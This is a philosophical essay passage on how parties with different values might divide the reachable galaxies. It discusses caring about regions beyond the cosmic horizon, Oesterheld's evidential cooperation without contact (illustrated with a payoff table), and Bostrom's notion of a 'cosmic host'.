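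Even views with no outside concerns would have reason to support a ban on experiments that might cause vacuum decay, because the resulting bubble could destroy their own shares. The ban would matter most early on, while the settlements were still close enough together for a single accident to destroy them all. Later, each view would need it mainly to protect itself from its nearest neighbours.

### Caring about places nobody can reach

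Suffering-minimisers have reason to care, during the negotiation, about galaxies they will later be unable to affect, because all 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and the settlement determines who gets each one. Similarly, people who write a will can't intervene after they die, which is a reason to write it carefully. Once the shares have separated, worrying about the other galaxies may reasonably seem pointless, since nothing the suffering-minimisers do can change them.

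A more ambitious argument is that places beyond the horizon aren't really part of our world. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a paper about how to count observers, remarks that for practical purposes, people beyond the horizon "may as well live in a different" universe. *Concluding Perspective*, a paper about the scope of cosmology, resists this kind of thinking by asking why galaxies that nobody here could ever observe should be less real than galaxies that will become visible in a trillion years. Neither paper is about ethics, but an ethical boundary at the horizon would have strange results.

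If suffering stopped counting once it was out of reach, the suffering in about three galaxies would stop counting every year, though nothing in those galaxies had changed. The horizon is also centred on each observer, so two people with the same values in galaxies 10 billion light years apart would disagree about whose pain mattered. Averagists who count only their own causal future have a similar problem, as in the example of Ann and Ben, who shared a theory and still worked against each other.

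More importantly, the moral views that cause trouble for a division don't depend on contact between the shares. People who judge a future by its suffering, average welfare or inequality count every share, even if the shares can never exchange a message. Averagists with a small enough share rank their own options much as an additive view would, but they still include everyone else in their average.

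Perhaps people would stop caring after a billion years without news. That could make a settlement more peaceful, but the animals would still be in pain, so the separation would have changed the suffering-minimisers' values without satisfying them.

### Compromise without contact

Some decision theorists think that parties can cooperate even if they can never communicate. Oesterheld calls this an "extraordinary claim" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Later writers call the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

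It starts from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must choose, without talking to the others, whether to cooperate or defect. Each person who cooperates gives every other participant $2, and each person who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, defecting pays $5 more. But each person gets only $5 if all 20 defect, compared with $38 if all 20 cooperate.

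According to *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your choice brings about, so you should defect. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should also consider what your choice is evidence of. If the others think as you do, your cooperating is evidence that they will cooperate too. If each of them is 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect, you can expect $7.60 more from them by cooperating, which is more than the $5 you give up. You break even at about 13 points.

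Oesterheld considers a universe so large that it contains many civilisations, some of which reason as we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. They could do 1 unit of good by their own values, or spend the same effort on a happy, artistic society that is worth 100 units to others. Somewhere else, someone who cares mainly about art faces the reverse choice in a world full of art and suffering. If each helps the other's cause, both do much better by their own standards. He argues that everyone who reasons this way should maximise the same weighted sum of all their values.

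The parties to a division could use this reasoning after they separate. Suppose the nature-lover counts nature in anyone's share and values a galaxy of suffering-free nature at 0.9. It can convert its 25 wild galaxies to suffering-free nature, and the suffering-minimiser can fill its 25 empty galaxies with the same.

| Who helps the other | Nature-lover's score | Suffering-minimiser's score |
|---|---|---|
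| Nobody | 25 | −25 |
| Only the suffering-minimiser | 47.5 | −25 |
| Only the nature-lover | 22.5 | 0 |
| Both | 45 | 0 |

The suffering-minimiser loses nothing by helping, so any link between the two decisions is enough reason for it to help. The nature-lover gives up 2.5 points by converting its galaxies and gains 22.5 if the suffering-minimiser has done its part, so it should convert them if doing so makes that at least 11 percentage points more likely. The same argument gives an isolated party a reason to keep an old promise, since breaking it would be evidence that others had broken theirs.

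The proposal requires the parties to care about places they can't affect, so a hedonist who counts only its own galaxies would have nothing to gain. Each party must also be able to do something the other values, and must know roughly what that is. And they must all accept that evidence of this kind is a reason to act. A causal decision theorist would say that converting the galaxies loses 2.5 points without changing anything in the other share, and many philosophers would agree.

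It is also unclear how strongly such decisions are linked. The nature-lover's choice may be strong evidence of what other nature-lovers choose but very weak evidence of what a suffering-minimiser chooses, since the suffering-minimiser's situation and motives are different. Oesterheld argues that people with different values can still reason alike about whether to cooperate. That seems plausible for two people weighing the same argument, but less so for civilisations that have developed separately for 100 billion years. Nobody knows how to measure the link, and the case for converting the galaxies fails if the link is 5 points instead of 11.

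Distance helps the argument in one respect. Oesterheld thinks the argument has few implications for how people on Earth deal with each other, because they usually have better evidence of what others will do. After separation, the nature-lover has no fresh evidence about the suffering-minimiser, so its own choice could matter more as a clue to what the other does. But their values might have drifted so far that neither knew what the other wanted. If the suffering-minimiser's descendants had come to prefer crystals to empty space, they might have filled their galaxies with crystals, and the nature-lover would get nothing in return.

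### Outsiders with preferences about our region

Beings beyond our reach may also care about what we do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *cosmic host* for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations beyond our horizon, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He suggests that if such a host exists, humans and any superintelligence they build may have prudential reasons, and perhaps moral ones, to respect its norms.

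In a division of the future, the host would be an outside party that cares about every share. But its members might disagree, and nobody has observed any of them or knows what they want. Bostrom recommends humility, which is hard to turn into terms for a settlement. If the host objected to suffering, the nature-lover would have one more reason to convert its own galaxies. If the host valued wild nature, the suffering-minimiser would face another opponent, which it could never meet or bargain with directly.
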